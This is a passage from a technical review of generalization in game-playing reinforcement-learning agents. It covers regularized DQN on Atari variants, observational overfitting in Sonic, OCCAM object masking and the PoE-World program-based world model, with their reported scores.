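### Training that never varies

Training on a single fixed game doesn't reward an agent for learning to handle changes in anything the game keeps constant, such as the paddle's height. If the height had varied during training, the weights for every height would have been trained, so position-specific weights would matter less. The obvious remedy is to train on many versions of the game.

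CoinRun was an early test bed for this. Its levels differ, so researchers can train an agent on some of them and measure how much lower it scores on the rest. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) used this gap to compare several ways of discouraging memorization. One was a form of Cutout, which covers random patches of the picture during training. The others were standard kinds of regularization, meaning changes to training that discourage a network from fitting its examples too closely:

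- Dropout switches off each unit in the network at random with some probability during training, so that the network cannot depend on a few of them. A probability of 0.1 worked best.
- L2 regularization penalizes large weights by adding (λ/2) × the sum of the squared weights to the quantity that training minimizes. The best setting was 0.0001.

All three improved results on new levels, but dropout narrowed the gap less than L2 regularization did. Dropout also slowed learning, so agents trained with it needed 512 million steps, twice as many as those trained with L2.

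Atari games offer far less variety. In *Generalization and Regularization in DQN*, Farebrother, Machado and Bowling (2018) count 414 built-in variants across 48 games, an average of fewer than nine per game. They trained DQN for 50 million frames on the default version of each of four games, with and without a combination of dropout and L2 regularization, and tested it on nine other variants. They also trained new agents on each variant for the same number of frames. The table gives averages over five runs.

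| Game and change | Ordinary DQN | Regularized DQN | Trained on this variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway: faster, heavier traffic with buses | 0.2 | 5.8 | 4.8 |
| Freeway: same traffic, and a hit sends the chicken back to the start | 0.1 | 4.4 | 0.0 |
| Freeway: some cars change speed | 15.8 | 20.6 | 29.9 |
| Hero: starts at level 5 | 82 | 117 | 1,425 |
| Hero: starts at a still later level | 34 | 30 | 326 |
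| Breakout: bricks invisible until hit | 43 | 31 | 68 |
| Space Invaders: moving shields | 259 | 456 | 754 |
| Space Invaders: moving shields and a wider ship | 140 | 146 | 699 |
| Space Invaders: aliens invisible until hit | 179 | 290 | 518 |

Ordinary DQN scored 31.4 on the default version of Freeway. That score halved when some cars sped up and slowed down, although the screen looked the same. In Hero, where the player explores caves to rescue miners, DQN sometimes reached level 4 from the usual start but did very badly when it started at level 5, which adds few new elements. Farebrother and colleagues suspect that it had memorized its route through the early levels.

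Regularization raised the average score in seven of the nine variants, but usually left it well below that of an agent trained on the variant. The two exceptions are the Freeway variants with heavier traffic, where the agents trained on the variant had hardly learned to cross. The researchers tuned the regularization strength on Freeway, trying many settings, which may inflate the results in that game. In Space Invaders, the gains varied so much between runs that the average is unreliable. With invisible aliens, for instance, the regularized score was 290 with a standard deviation of 258.

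Better evidence for overfitting comes from testing the Freeway agents every 500,000 frames during training. On the two variants with heavier traffic, the ordinary agent's score rose and then fell, even as the agent kept improving on the default version. Regularized agents kept improving on the variants for most of their training.

Regularization helped more when agents could train further on the changed game. After another 50 million frames on the Hero variant that starts at level 5, the regularized agent averaged 4,105 points and the ordinary one 497, less than a new agent trained from scratch. In both Freeway variants with heavier traffic, the regularized agent reached 25.4, while new agents averaged no more than 7.5 even after 100 million frames. The regularized agent did better than those new agents in six of the nine variants, so its network had evidently learned something reusable even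 though its original policy had failed. Retraining only the convolutional layers and resetting the rest was usually worse than retraining the whole network, so some of what it reused was in the later layers.

These results support the idea that narrow experience leads to brittle policies, as does the improvement Witty and colleagues got from random openings in Amidar. They also show the limits of regularization, which can discourage a network from relying too heavily on details of the default game but cannot teach it to recognize a bus.

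Training on varied Atari games is becoming faster. In *JAXtari*, PPO can train for 100 million steps on one graphics processor in under an hour from pixels, or in less than 17 minutes from lists of objects. Its designers can also make changes that were not possible through the console's memory, such as moving the ladders in Kangaroo. However, they tested agents trained only on the ordinary versions of 15 games, and those agents generally did worse on modified versions and rarely did better. The designers also caution that a policy trained in one simulator cannot be expected to work in another without retraining, because even small differences in how the game is implemented can break it.

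### Cues that always agree

More experience does not help if it never separates a useful cue from a misleading one. Suppose a Pong agent chooses the height of its paddle as a mixture of two others:

target height = α × ball's height + (1 − α) × opponent's height

If an agent's target height is α × the ball's height + (1 − α) × the opponent's height, and the two heights are always equal during training, every value of α gives the same target and earns the same reward, so training doesn't favor α = 1, which follows only the ball. If the opponent then stops at 80 while the ball is at 20, an agent with α = 1 goes to 20, one with α = 0.5 goes to 50, and one with α = 0 goes to 80.

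Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, describe the general problem. They treat what the agent sees as a combination of two pictures of the same latent state s:

observation = h(f(s), g(s))

Here f produces the part of the picture that matters, which is the same in every version of the game, g produces decoration that differs between versions, and h combines the two. Observational overfitting occurs when a policy comes to depend on the decoration. Its size is the average reward on the training versions minus the average over all versions. Because only the picture varies, a drop in reward cannot mean that the new versions are harder to play, as long as the useful part of the picture is still visible.

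In a simplified control problem with linear equations, the researchers showed that training on one version leaves a whole family of equally good solutions, which mix the two sources just as α does above. For a one-step version of the problem, they proved that ordinary gradient descent cannot remove the part of the solution that relies on decoration. In longer problems, the gap grew roughly with the square root of the number of decorative inputs. Adding or widening layers narrowed the gap, even though the larger networks could not represent any new policies. Bigger networks are not a dependable fix, though, since the Amidar experiments point weakly the other way. Halving the dense layers there helped in most of the changed games.

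Song and colleagues also found the problem in Sonic the Hedgehog. They trained agents on 47 levels, rewarding them for moving right, and tested them on 11 others. Saliency maps highlighted the scoreboard and timer in the corner, as well as clouds and other scenery that moved as the character advanced. To test whether an agent could play using the scoreboard alone, the researchers trained one that could see nothing else. It still reached the training target of 5,000 points. The scoreboard doesn't show the obstacles ahead, so the agent must have learned what to do at each point in the levels, using the display to time its actions.

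The researchers then covered the scoreboard with a black rectangle during training. The average reward on the test levels rose from 1,052 to 1,141 with DQN's network and from 1,130 to 1,250 with IMPALA's, with a standard deviation between runs of about 40. The agents had been using a misleading cue, but removing it raised their reward by only about a tenth. The scenery and all the other differences between levels remained. Atari agents may use the display similarly, as Atrey and colleagues found when they changed the score shown to an Amidar agent.

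### Masking everything but the objects

Object-centric inputs remove whole classes of possible cues in advance, whereas a person can cover a scoreboard only after noticing that it is a problem. One such method is OCCAM (Object-Centric Attention via Masking), which Blüml and colleagues tested with PPO and which produced the white boxes in the recolored games described earlier. In OCCAM, a program finds the objects and blacks out everything else, and the agent's usual convolutional network receives the last four masked pictures.

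The researchers tested two more versions besides the white boxes and the one that keeps each object's own shades. One gives each kind of object its own shade, and the other puts each kind in a separate picture, or plane. They compared all four with ordinary pixels and with a plain list of objects and their properties. All the agents trained on the ordinary games, and the table gives their scores before and after a change. Each score combines 30 games from three training runs.

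| Game and change | Pixels | Own shades | White boxes | Separate planes | Object list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amidar: player drawn as a paint roller | 565 → 150 | 491 → 323 | 520 → 541 | 526 → 527 | 199 → 202 |
| Amidar: enemies drawn as pigs | 565 → 555 | 491 → 352 | 520 → 531 | 526 → 108 | 199 → 322 |
| Pong: lazy enemy | 21 → −4 | 21 → 20 | 21 → 11 | 21 → 12 | 21 → −21 |
| Freeway: cars stopped | 32 → 7 | 33 → 0 | 33 → 0 | 33 → 8 | 30 → 0 |
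| Ms. Pac-Man: second level | 3,174 → 168 | 5,880 → 435 | 4,833 → 426 | 7,188 → 264 | 1,697 → 73 |
| River Raid: straight river | 7,849 → 6,689 | 7,939 → 2,904 | 8,077 → 2,705 | 7,954 → 2,932 | 3,934 → 3,063 |

Redrawing the characters in Amidar had no real effect on the agent that saw objects as white boxes, because the boxes hide what an object looks like. The agent that saw each kind of object on a separate plane failed when the enemies became pigs, perhaps because the program treated pigs as a new kind of object and put them on a plane where the agent was not used to seeing enemies. If so, this agent depended on how objects were labeled instead of how they looked.

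The Pong results are more surprising. Masking leaves both the ball and the opponent in the picture, so an agent can still infer the ball's height from the opponent's, yet every masked agent did much better against the lazy enemy than the agent that saw pixels. Delfosse and colleagues had argued that avoiding this shortcut requires extracting the objects as symbols that a person can inspect and edit. Blüml and colleagues disagree, and point out that the agent with the object list lost every point. They suggest that masking draws attention to the objects and that convolution, unlike an object list, favors relations between things that are close together, such as a ball about to hit a paddle.

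However, the remedy was not reliable. With white boxes, the 95% confidence interval for the score against the lazy enemy ran from −2 to 20, so some games went far worse than others. The same agents kept all 21 points when the opponent was hidden, so they did not need to see it, but an opponent in the wrong place could still mislead them. The best type of mask also depended on the test conditions. Without sticky actions, the agent that saw objects in their own shades scored highest against the lazy enemy, with 20 points. With sticky actions, its score fell to 12, and the agent with separate planes did best with 17.

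In River Raid, masking made agents more brittle. The player flies a jet along a winding river, and the masks hide the banks. The masked agents still scored as well as the one that saw pixels, because the river takes the same course in every game, so they could learn it by playing. When the researchers straightened the river, the masked agents lost about two-thirds of their score, compared with 15% for PPO with pixels. The straight river is probably not harder, since a DQN agent that saw pixels improved from 8,987 to 13,066. The masked agents apparently had to rely on a memorized course because they couldn't see the banks.

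No kind of input let agents solve the second level of Ms. Pac-Man or reliably cross the empty road in Freeway. The Freeway scores for pixels and separate planes varied a lot, with confidence intervals from 0 to 20, and PPO with pixels kept its full score in Derstroff and colleagues' later test of stopped cars. Masking protects an agent well against new colors and backgrounds if the program can still find and label the objects. It also helps with some misleading relations between objects, but it does not prepare an agent for changes to the layout or rules.

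### Programs that model the game

The agents discussed so far learn which action to take. A world model instead predicts what will happen after each action, and a planner uses these predictions to choose an action. If the rules of the game stay the same, a good model should still work when the objects are shifted, as the Schema Network's did in Breakout.

A neural network can learn such a model from pictures, but its predictions may break the rules of the game. Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *PoE-World*, cite one called Diamond, which sometimes predicts that the player will teleport or walk through a wall, even after learning from almost 100 hours of recorded play. They built their own model out of short Python programs written by a large language model. One program might encode the rule that a player who touches a skull dies, and another that pressing left on a platform moves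 the player two pixels left.

The system turns each program into a set of probabilities for what comes next. A program that makes no prediction about some property gives every value the same probability. The system then multiplies the programs' probabilities together, with a weight θ for each program:

P(next) ∝ P₁(next)^θ₁ × P₂(next)^θ₂ × …

For example, suppose an object can move only to A or B. A program with weight 1 gives A a probability of 0.9, and a program with weight 0.5 gives it 0.2. The product is 0.9 × √0.2 = 0.40 for A and 0.1 × √0.8 = 0.09 for B, so the combined probability of A is about 82%. Training adjusts the weights to maximize the probability of the recorded play and discards programs whose weights become very small. The system also learns constraints that rule out physically impossible scenes.

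The language model received one demonstration of fewer than 1,000 frames for each of two games, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. The demonstrations showed how things worked but not how to win, and the one for Montezuma's Revenge earned no reward. The researchers then tested the system on both games and on an altered version of each, without demonstrating the altered versions. The altered Pong has three balls and three opponents. The altered Montezuma's Revenge has more enemies and ladders, in a new layout that resembles Kangaroo.

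| Agent | Pong | Altered Pong | Montezuma's Revenge | Altered Montezuma's Revenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random play | −20.7 | −20.0 | 0 | 0 |
| PoE-World with a planner | −12.3 | −13.7 | 100 | 100 |
| WorldCoder with a planner | −17.0 | −19.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Language model choosing each action | −20.0 | −20.7 | 0 | 0 |
| PPO, 100,000 steps | −21.0 | −18.7 | 0 | 0 |
| PPO, 20 million steps | 17.0 | 1.3 | 0 | 0 |

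PoE-World did about as well in the altered games as in the originals. Its programs refer to kinds of objects, so a rule about how a ball bounces applies to three balls as easily as to one. On frames from random play, it also correctly predicted 76% of the properties of moving objects in Montezuma's Revenge and 83% in the altered version.

It still played Pong poorly, losing by roughly 21 to 9 in the original game and 21 to 7 in the altered one. In Montezuma's Revenge, 100 points means only that the player picked up the first key. The planner did this in five of nine attempts in the original and four of nine in the altered version, compared with two of nine in each without the constraints. A model that transfers is evidently not enough to play well, because the planner must also find a good sequence of actions.

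The PPO scores do not show how well a trained PPO agent handles the altered games. Piriyakulkij and colleagues plot its progress separately for each version, which suggests that it trained on the version it was tested on. PoE-World's own test may not have been strictly zero-shot either, since it could practice for up to 3,000 steps beforehand.

WorldCoder, an earlier system, also uses a language model to write a world model, but as one program instead of many. Its program for Montezuma's Revenge had fewer than 100 lines, compared with more than 4,000 for PoE-World, and it predicted that the player could fly around the map. The language model that chose each action directly did about as badly as random play in all four games. It had no skill in the original games to lose, so its scores don't measure its robustness.

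PoE-World would also be hard to extend to the other perturbations. It needs a list of objects from another program, which the researchers had to adjust by hand for both games. A new color or a blurred picture would therefore test that program before it tested the learned rules. A new rule, such as letting the ball pass through bricks, would make some of the old predictions wrong, and the system would need examples of the new behavior before it could correct them.
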